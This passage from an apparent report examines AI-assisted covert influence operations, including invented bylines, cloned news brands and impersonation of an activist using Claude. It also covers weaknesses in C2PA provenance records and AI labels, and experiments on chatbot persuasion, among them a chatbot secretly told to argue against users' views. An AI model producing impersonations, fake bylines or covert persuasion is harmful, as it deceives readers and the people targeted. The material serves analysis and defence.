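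The operation had its widest-reaching success without the research center. In May 2026, by their own account, the operators emailed schools in Lima from an address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, and a Polish report then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

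OpenAI rated the operation category 5, its highest rating so far. The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, but OpenAI did find the press stories. The hoax may not have changed anyone's mind, since the politician probably disliked Bandera already. The emails must have cost almost nothing. They worked because schools obey education authorities and the operators knew which historical figure would anger Poles.

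### Writers who don't exist

An Iranian operation that OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines" invented seven writers, most of them supposedly American, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen existing outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to assess it against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. They approved the revisions it suggested, then had it write a covering email to the editor. They also had it write a professional biography for one of the invented writers. Several of the writers had social media profiles, and an editor who searched for a name could also find earlier articles, so each published article made the next pitch more convincing.

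The *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida, got one column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied it with articles for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and, because he trusted PeaceVoice, didn't check who the author was. PeaceVoice didn't know who the author was either. The operators borrowed credibility twice, first from PeaceVoice and then from the newspaper.

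Some of the articles needed no editor's approval because they appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can post. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers, according to NBC News figures that NPR cites.

Mina points out that these articles misled readers about who was making the arguments, though the arguments themselves weren't necessarily false. As in the cheap-talk models, the deception matters because readers would discount a column against the war if they knew an Iranian operation had commissioned it.

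A few minutes of checking could have exposed at least one of the writers. Ervin B. Hoskins claimed to be American, but Instagram's public account information placed him in Iran. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The operation was still getting articles published in October. Small newsrooms have little incentive to check. If one submission in 200 comes from an invented writer and each check takes half an hour, an editor spends 100 hours for every fake caught.

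PeaceVoice responded by tightening its rules on AI-generated submissions. Those rules would not stop someone from submitting a human-written article under a false name. A video call with the contributor would help more, but it no longer proves identity, because software can swap faces in real time. OpenAI describes a user, probably in China, who asked for help installing such software.

Other operations have used the same method. One that praised Russia's role in Africa put out 53 articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research archive, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. Newspapers including South Africa's *Sunday Independent* published articles under his name.

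Planted articles can also make fake comments look better founded by giving them a news story to cite. After the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone* reported on Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian accused of leading a cult, an operation defending him used ChatGPT to edit a rebuttal, which appeared online the next day under a journalist's name. Fake accounts then cited the rebuttal in comments attacking the magazine under its posts about music.

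### Copied brands and copied people

The best-known Russian campaign of this type, Doppelganger, copied the design of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and *The Guardian* and published invented articles at web addresses that closely resembled the newspapers' own. The campaign began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of its domains.

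A cloned page can look exactly like the original, but it doesn't inherit the newspaper's audience. People who type in the real address or open the newspaper's app never see the copy, so the operators have to lure readers there through posts and adverts. The lack of an existing audience is probably why Doppelganger's posts drew so few views despite the newspapers' famous names.

Operation Overload, which puts broadcasters' logos on fake videos, has the same problem. Its one big success in early 2025, the video claiming that USAID paid celebrities to visit Ukraine, carried the logo of the American entertainment channel E! News. The logo made the video plausible, but it reached millions because people with huge followings, including Elon Musk, shared it.

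Some operators claim a connection to a real outlet instead of copying it. A Russian operation that ran invented news sites for African and British readers seemed to have "information partnerships" with several British websites. OpenAI's investigators at first believed the partnerships were real and rated the operation category 3. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to category 2 in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

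AI makes it much easier to copy an individual. Mina describes a case exposed by Anthropic in which an operator gave the company's model Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, didn't know they were dealing with an impersonator. Very few people may see such messages, so they would score low on reach. But someone who thinks a trusted activist is writing to them privately may reveal names or plans, which is worth more to a hostile government than thousands of views.

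### Paid and unwitting voices

A campaign can also pay someone who already has an audience. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee, which news organisations identified as Tenet Media. The company paid popular right-wing commentators to make videos. Prosecutors said the people behind the scheme invented a wealthy investor to hide the source of the money from two of the commentators.

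The company's videos had more than 16 million views on YouTube, which works out at about 60 cents a view. The American anti-Trump campaign of 2020 paid about 0.6 cents each time it showed someone an advert, a hundredth as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out views on other platforms and because people give more attention to a favourite commentator they chose to watch than to an advert they scroll past. Still, using an audience's trust in a real person was expensive, and AI doesn't reduce what such a person charges.

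Hiring people who don't know their employer is cheaper. Russia did this before generative AI, with an apparently independent news site linked to the Internet Research Agency in 2020, and OpenAI compares Dark Clark's research center to that site. Lautman also describes Politology, a Russian network that may be connected to Dark Clark. Politology's more than 60 operatives recruited journalists and paid local outlets to run stories, according to leaked documents published by the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories and its partners. Unwitting staff can answer questions honestly and pass a background check. But they can notice something odd and talk about it, a risk operators don't run with software.

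### Whether borrowed credibility travels further

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operations' ratings are consistent with this difference in reach.

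| Operation | Where its credibility came from | Breakout rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark Clark | An education authority, then the press | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Small and medium-sized outlets | 4 |
| No Bell (the Godsin articles) | African news sites | Low 4 |
| Trolling Stone (the Rudnev case) | Argentinian news sites | Low 4 |
| International Burke Institute | An invented institute | Low 3 |
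| Stop News | Invented news brands | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | None | 2 |
| Data Center Bandwagon, comments | None | 2 |
| Tech and Tariffs, comments | None | 1 |

This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because the scale is partly circular. An operation reaches category 4 when mainstream outlets carry its material, so planting an article in one is enough, even if nobody reads it. Stop News was placed in category 2 with about 255,000 YouTube views, and some category 4 operations may well have had fewer readers.

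Bogus Bylines offers the best comparison because the same operators both posted comments and placed articles in outlets, largely about the same war. Their comments got few likes, views or replies. One of the outlets that published their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), but nobody has published figures for how many people read the articles. The operators placed only six or seven articles a month, whereas the instructions in the Rudnev case required each fake account to post 20 times a day.

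At most, the comparison suggests that borrowed credibility gets a campaign into places that comments don't reach. It doesn't show that more people believed the campaign. The cases of the Burke Institute and Stop News suggest that inventing a source works less well than getting into an existing one, presumably because an invented source starts with no audience.

### What AI made cheap

Many of these campaigns used to be recognizable by their language. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish. AI now supplies fluent prose in an outlet's style, along with biographies, pitches, profile pictures and logos. Producing these used to take skill, so an editor could treat them as weak evidence that a contributor was genuine. Now that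 genuine and fake contributors can both supply them easily, they no longer help an editor tell the two apart, much as tailored proposals on Freelancer.com stopped distinguishing between applicants.

Other sources of credibility have stayed expensive. Dark Clark still paid salaries to get original research. A user linked to the pro-Russian network Rybar asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal whose most ambitious project, apparently for election interference in Africa, had an annual budget of up to $600,000. The project included local agents and large events. An editor's approval also remains hard to get at outlets that check submissions. The Bogus Bylines articles appeared in small and medium-sized outlets, which probably give an article less credibility.

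A long track record is hard to fake, but a campaign can buy one. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* describes a company that acquired dozens of legitimate news titles and published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names. After the news site Futurism investigated, the company admitted that bylines didn't identify real people and that credentials were fabricated. Its motive seems commercial, but a political campaign could do the same. As local newspapers fail, their names may become cheap to buy at the same time as the flood of machine-generated content makes them more valuable to campaigns.

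Operators also lose some secrecy by using AI. The Russians behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to make campaign material. Those reports helped expose them. An operation that ran its own model would avoid this risk, but it would still have to deal with editors, employees and schools, any of whom might ask questions.

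### Manipulators who already have a reputation

Politicians, governments and partisan media already have an audience that believes them, so they don't need to borrow credibility. A president's post has from the start the prominent backing that Dark Clark needed a chain of schools and newspapers to get. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of an arrested protester that had been altered to make her appear to be crying. The previous September, Donald Trump posted and later deleted an AI-generated video, styled as a Fox News report, in which he seemed to promise Americans access to hospitals with miraculous "medbeds".

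Some synthetic posts by established actors are less deceptive. In October 2025 the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns published a fabricated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. He had said the words in an interview, and a small label disclosed the use of AI, but the software invented his apparent relish in saying them. Partisan media can also mislead by accident. That autumn Fox News reported on videos of people threatening to loot shops over cuts to food aid, then rewrote the story because the videos were AI-generated.

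Rybar falls between an open propagandist and a covert campaign. Its main Telegram channel, which has about 1.4 million subscribers, posted ChatGPT's text under its own name. Subscribers know that Rybar supports Russia, so they can take its bias into account. But the same ChatGPT user also produced comments that appeared on accounts with no declared link to Rybar, where readers had no such warning. In this operation, which OpenAI called Fish Food, a post's reach seemed to depend mostly on the account's popularity, so AI mainly saves writing time for an actor that already has a large audience.

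Extra trust in established actors would favour the truth only if they lost more by lying than they gained. Suppose a lie is worth 5 to a newspaper, its reputation is worth 100, and there is a 30% chance that readers find out. If they would then withdraw 40% of their trust, the expected loss is 12, so the newspaper doesn't lie. Suppose a politician has the same reputation, potential gain and chance of exposure, but supporters who value loyalty over accuracy would withdraw only 5% of their trust. The expected loss is then 1.5, so the politician benefits from lying.

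Now suppose saturation doubles the value of being believed, which doubles both the gain from a lie and the value of a reputation. The newspaper's expected loss from lying rises to 24 and its gain to 10, so it has an even stronger reason to be honest. The politician gains the same 10 but has an expected loss of only 3, so the politician's incentive to lie also grows.

In this example, readers protect the public by discovering lies and objecting to them. A source can be old and famous without having such readers. A politician can stay famous for decades while supporters forgive every falsehood, and a state broadcaster can keep its audience because the government has closed its rivals. The liar's dividend may even make lying safer for such actors.

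## Whether labels and provenance records can carry trust

A newspaper's reputation protects readers only if they can tell which stories come from it, and Doppelganger's copies of *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde* relied on people not checking. Technology companies have developed provenance records that let anyone check where a file came from. Lawmakers have mostly chosen the simpler remedy of labeling AI-made content for viewers.

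### How a signed record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out how the records work. For example, when a reporter photographs a flood, a camera that supports the standard can attach a provenance record to the photo.

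1. The camera notes facts about the picture, such as the time, the place and the camera model. C2PA calls these assertions.
2. The camera computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the picture. It lists the hash and the assertions in a claim, signs the claim with a secret key, and embeds the whole package, called a manifest, in the image file.
3. When a picture editor crops the photograph, the editing software adds a second manifest, which records the crop and refers back to the first. The software signs this with its own key.
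4. A viewer opens the file in a checking program, called a validator. It recomputes the hash, checks the signatures, and shows who signed the file and what they recorded.

Anyone can create a key, so a signature means little unless someone confirms who owns the key. C2PA (2025) adopted the kind of certificate that already secures websites, in which an issuer confirms that a key belongs to a particular company, such as Nikon.

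A watermark is a pattern in the picture itself. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an AI-generated image in ways that people can't see but software can detect. A watermark can show that a particular company's AI made the image, but it doesn't give an edit history. A screenshot is a new file, so it loses the original's provenance manifest. The watermark may survive a screenshot, though enough editing can make it undetectable.

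A label is the text viewers see, such as "AI-generated". Either the person posting adds it, or the platform does after finding a manifest or watermark.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular key signed the file, and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that credentials can document how a file was made but not whether the event in it happened. A camera will sign a picture of a staged scene, or of a screen showing an AI image. A genuine photograph of an old flood keeps its valid signature when someone posts it and claims it was taken yesterday. The recorded date could expose the false claim, but only if the date is reliable and viewers look at it.

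The date in a provenance record may not be reliable. In the security analysis *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can replace a file's official timestamp without breaking the signature. They also changed the location recorded by a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. The phone leaves the location field unprotected so that users can remove it for privacy.

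Attackers can also misuse a key. The researchers describe how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional. Records made honestly can also fail verification. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

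Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the C2PA provenance standard for journalism or legal evidence. Most of the flaws they describe look fixable, and the coalition behind the standard adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026. But even a perfect signature would show only where a file came from. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that viewers may mistake a credible provenance record for proof that the content is true. A campaign could exploit that mistake by putting a false caption on a signed photograph.

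### Which marks a deceiver can copy or leave off

A mark separates honest senders from deceivers only if deceivers find it too expensive, and the available marks differ greatly on this test.

| Mark | What it can show | How a deceiver gets round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper's signature | The newspaper signed this file | Post without a signature |
| Camera's signature | A particular device signed this file | Photograph a screen, misuse a key, or post without a signature |
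| Watermark | A particular AI tool made this | Use a tool without a watermark, or damage it |
| "AI-generated" label | Someone declared or detected AI use | Say nothing |

A self-declared label is the worst at carrying trust. It usually makes people less willing to believe a post, so honest users of AI lose credibility, which deceivers can avoid by leaving the label off. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, calls such a label a conventional signal, meaning that it is reliable only if other people punish those who misuse it. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend magazine images without saying so, and feared that viewers would scroll past a labelled post. Newspapers often don't disclose their use of AI either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that only 4% of the articles checked for disclosure acknowledged AI's help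 in writing them.

A watermark is harder to avoid because the company behind the AI tool adds it whether or not the user wants it. But a campaign that runs its own model, as the Chinese operators targeting Japan's prime minister reportedly did, can leave the watermark out.

The Doppelganger campaign could copy *Der Spiegel*'s design, but not its digital signature, which requires a key that only *Der Spiegel* holds. A signature protects readers only if they expect one and notice when it is missing.

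A camera's signature is only as reliable as the system for dealing with misused keys. In the earlier example, a forger gained 5 by being believed, so a fake that cost 8 wasn't worth making. Suppose a false signature also costs 8 at first, but only 2 once someone publishes a method for getting one. Forgers then start signing their fakes, and the signature stops being informative until the manufacturer revokes the certificate and validators recognize the revocation. If checking for revocation is optional, the cost of using a false signature stays low.

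Signing a lie also carries no extra penalty unless readers know the signer and hold the lie against them. The veracity bonds that Barbosa and colleagues proposed would make signing a lie costly even for a publisher with no reputation to lose.

### What labels do to belief

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and half of each kind written by ChatGPT. The researchers randomly varied which headlines carried a label. An AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 for a label saying "False". The AI label had about the same effect on true and false headlines, and it also made headlines written by people less credible.

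In the second experiment, some British and American participants learned what the label meant. The label had no detectable effect on those told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. Participants who got no explanation reacted as though AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. An unexplained label therefore harms a newspaper that uses AI lightly as much as a content farm, though the harm is small. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also reports lower perceived accuracy but limited broader effects.

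Labels on images had more worrying side effects. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 social media posts. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image labelled, and the last saw labels that were wrong a third of the time. The percentages below are rough conversions of their model's estimates for a typical participant and post, with the two labelled groups combined.

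| Post | Judged correctly without labels | Judged correctly with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 86% |
| False claim, human-made image | 72% | 68% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 40% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 36% |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. Participants seem to have judged the claim by the label, so it helped them with false posts that used AI images but misled them on other posts. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false with labels (average *d*′ of 0.41) than without them (0.47), though that difference was only just significant.

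This matters because many campaigns don't need AI images. Suppose a fifth of false posts use AI images and the rest use human-made ones. That is about the AI share that EDMO's fact-checkers found in March 2026. On these estimates, introducing labels would lower the share of false posts that people reject from about 74% to 72%. A campaign could gain by using real photographs with false captions instead. But the participants knew they were meant to spot false claims, and half the posts they saw had AI images, so the numbers for a real feed could be quite different.

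### Credit for unmarked items

The extra belief in false posts with human-made images may be an example of the implied truth effect, in which unmarked items seem more credible because other items carry a warning. Researchers first found this effect with fact-checkers' labels, and participants may have assumed that a post without a warning had passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain how the labelling works.

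Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover. In their second experiment, labels raised ratings of unlabelled headlines by 0.04 on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. This interval rules out a large effect on headlines, but not a small one. Pictures may work differently, since people may take an unlabelled photograph as direct evidence of an event.

If the effect is real, partial labelling makes unlabelled fakes more believable. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' August 2026 sample, only 14 of the 43 deepfakes found through risk-related keywords carried a platform's AI label. Viewers who expected every deepfake to be labelled would have had an extra reason to believe the other 29.

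Labels can also draw attention to the mixture of human and machine-made content. The Replicant Effect is the earlier finding that people distrust marketplace profiles they believe are AI-written only when those profiles appear among human-written ones. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed participants identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and varied only what they were told about the author, so the distrust came entirely from beliefs about authorship. If this carries over to news, an AI label should reduce trust most when only some content is labelled.

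### Showing the evidence instead

Viewers mostly want to know whether a claim is true, and they can't learn that from a label about authorship. Zhang and colleagues also tested a "Made with AI" banner and a panel showing how many of a text's claims had support in the experiment where people couldn't tell fluent fabrications from accurate texts. Participants rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

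| What participants saw | Fabricated texts | Accurate texts | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

The panel had a large effect, but the researchers had made sure that it was always right in the experiment. When they built a working version and tried it on 200 AI-generated answers, it could barely identify the false ones, scoring 0.535 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting supporting sources alone scored 0.47, because a popular misconception can have plenty of sources. The working version also took 17 to 26 seconds per text on average. The experiment shows that people will follow the panel when it is right, and they would probably have followed it if it had been wrong. A campaign that published the same story on dozens of websites might even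 get its claims marked as well supported.

LeeYouk tested a feed in which creators explain how and why they used AI and build up a public history of these disclosures. The test involved 15 creators and 15 viewers and used images about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers consulted the histories, but approving of a creator's openness didn't consistently lead them to trust the image. The test was too small and too short to show whether creators would keep disclosing honestly once disclosure earned them a reputation.

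An honest publisher can also lose readers by disclosing how it uses AI. LeeYouk cites research in which detailed explanations of a newsroom's AI use led people to check sources more, but also to trust the newsroom less and subscribe less often. The participants still said they preferred detailed disclosures.

### A market without marks

When no label tells them who wrote a book, some Amazon reviewers suspect AI. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) used a language model to classify 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers. The model classified 38 reviews, or 4.4%, as suspecting AI authorship. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category.

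Some reviewers had good evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or AI-generated pictures in a colouring book. Others gave none, and two said that books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released, were AI-generated. Some readers now call prose they find dull "AI-generated", so writing a book without AI doesn't clear its author of the accusation.

Self-published books attracted more suspicion of AI use than books from established publishers, averaging 1.80 compared with 1.15 on a ten-point scale of how prominent the accusation was. Self-published books may well contain more AI text, so the suspicion could be partly justified. The difference also suggests that a publisher's name partly serves as a provenance mark.

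The accusations didn't clearly hurt sales. Books with at least one accusation had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so any book that accusations had kept off the bestseller lists would be missing.

### Adoption by the end of 2026

Signing is slowly reaching ordinary devices. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support C2PA, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Nikon has added C2PA support to cameras, and Google has added it to the Pixel 10 Pro phone. Adobe's editing software and several image generators attach provenance records to their output. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) notes that camera makers weigh the feature against production costs and competitive pressure.

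Provenance records are most often lost on upload, because most platforms strip them. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues posted images and videos from ten AI tools to four platforms and checked a day later whether the platforms had labelled them automatically.

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
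| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

In an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads and TikTok about a third. The two tests used different files, but the gap in results is large enough to suggest that labelling has improved. Detection is still uneven. Neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled the files from OpenAI's tools, although these carried both C2PA records and watermarks.

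When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were missing. Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise some of the content, which suggests that watermarks survive uploading better than provenance records do. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached its own label information to the downloaded file.

These tests used unaltered files from ordinary accounts. An operator who wants to avoid a label can remove the metadata first, so the detection rates for campaigns are probably lower.

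Platforms have done less to mark genuine material. YouTube can show "Captured with a camera" when a C2PA record supports it, but puts the notice in the video's description, where someone scrolling through clips is unlikely to see it.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them visibly. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Act exempts individuals acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so many social media users have no duty to disclose. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms can take against serious risks, but doesn't directly require them.

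California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to embed hidden disclosures in generated images, audio and video, and to offer users a visible one. An amendment passed in 2025 imposes duties on large platforms from January 2027 and on makers of new cameras and phones from 2028. China's rules, in force since September 2025, cover AI providers and the platforms that carry their output. India amended its platform rules in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic images, audio and video.

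These laws give companies that a regulator can fine more reason to label their content. They do little to deter a covert operator in another country who is already hiding their identity. They will probably affect campaigns mainly indirectly, through watermarks in the popular tools that careless operators use.

### Who can sign, and who loses

Signatures could help most against the liar's dividend. A valid camera record on the photograph of the graves in Minab would have given its defenders a quick answer to people who called it AI-generated. It wouldn't have persuaded anyone who thought the Iranian government had staged the scene, but a false accusation of staging is harder to make when other photographers can visit the site.

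As signing spreads, people who can't sign become less credible. In the earlier example, 30% of recordings were fake and no fake was signed. The table extends that example to photographs and other rates of signing.

| Share of genuine photographs with a record | Belief in a photograph without one |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 70% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 2% |

At 5% adoption, viewers can learn almost nothing from a missing provenance record, so neither honest people without the tools nor campaigns posting unsigned fakes lose much. At 90%, a missing record is a strong warning, and viewers treat an honest witness much like a forger if the witness's phone is too old to create a record, the record has expired, or software has removed it.

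Platforms currently strip provenance records, which prevents both the benefit and the harm. If 90% of genuine photographs started with a record but platforms removed nine out of ten, only 9% would reach viewers with one. A viewer's belief that an unsigned photograph is genuine would then be 68%, almost the same as if nobody signed.

A large newspaper can buy compatible cameras, keep its keys safe and publish signed originals on its own website, where no platform can strip the signatures. A freelancer may not be able to do any of this. Some people also have good reasons not to sign. A protester who films police violence may be safer if the file doesn't reveal the device, the time or the place. *The Birthmark Standard* proposes a way for cameras to prove that a picture came from a real sensor without identifying which of thousands of devices took it, and would have journalism and press freedom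 groups run its register. Until such a system works on cheap phones, widespread signing would favour established outlets over the witnesses they often depend on.

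## Chatbots as persuaders and as targets

Signatures and reputations protect only people who ask where a message came from. A campaign might get around this protection by arguing so well that people don't ask, or by getting its claims into the answers of chatbots, which many people now consult instead of reading sources.

### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to argue for one side, and rated it again. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, compared with about 6.9 for a 200-word message from the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the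 effect remained.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of changing people's preferences between candidates in real elections. Participants in the United States, Canada and Poland had a short conversation with a model that supported one of the top two candidates. The researchers found larger effects than video adverts usually have, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

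In both sets of experiments, the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models moved people by 10.6 points when told to focus on facts and evidence, and by 8.3 points when just told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points.

The facts were often wrong. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. The accurate share fell from 78% to 62%, so the average conversation contained at least nine false claims instead of about two. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling another model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both papers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing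 facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But someone running a campaign who doesn't care about accuracy can produce many factual claims without checking them.

Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared them with 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points and the AI by about 12.9. The AI replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

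This limit matters for covert campaigns because an account that pretends to be a person would give itself away by replying with 300 words in under a second. It would have to give up about 4 points of the AI's advantage, but it would still argue as well as a coached debater. An operator running a swarm of AI personas could have thousands of such conversations at once.

### Whether persuasion needs a trusted source

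People in these experiments had little reason to trust whoever was arguing with them. In the election study, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In the contest with debaters, nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this increase by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it could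 have removed at most about a fifth of the effect.

The label may have served partly as a recommendation because the model was called an expert. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) also describes an experiment in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. The evidence on labels is mixed, but labels clearly don't stop a good argument from persuading people.

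A headline gives readers little to judge except its source, while an argument also gives them reasons. But those reasons depend on facts that most readers can't check. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied, so participants were trusting a stranger's facts, whether or not they realized it.

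Signalling theory suggests one reason why arguments full of facts persuade people. Someone who could quickly produce a dozen relevant facts used to be someone who knew the subject, because learning them took time. With AI, people can now do this without knowing the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among several possible explanations, though their data can't separate it from the simpler one that each new fact persuades people a little more. If the signalling explanation is right, audiences may eventually discount arguments full of facts, as employers on Freelancer.com discounted polished proposals.

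None of these experiments tested a source that people actively distrust. A participant who hears from an unknown chatbot in a university study may assume that the researchers wouldn't let it lie. The same argument might be much less persuasive if people knew it came from a Russian operation.

### Persuasion outside the survey

Researchers paid the participants in all of these experiments, but a campaign has to get people to start talking and keep them interested. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came much closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups.

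For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
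| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical number of words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The one-point change in the vote is too small to distinguish from zero. This is partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the stealth group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the effect was also small among users who had at least one such conversation because of the hidden instruction. It was an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, which suggests that a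 passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument.

The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that wariness protects people. Users recognised the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them, and it still changed many of their minds.

On these figures, one openly persuasive conversation with one user in eleven would shift average opinion about as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion aimed at every user. However, few people seek out political conversations with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when elections and voting came up in about 0.51% of Americans' conversations with Claude and only 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

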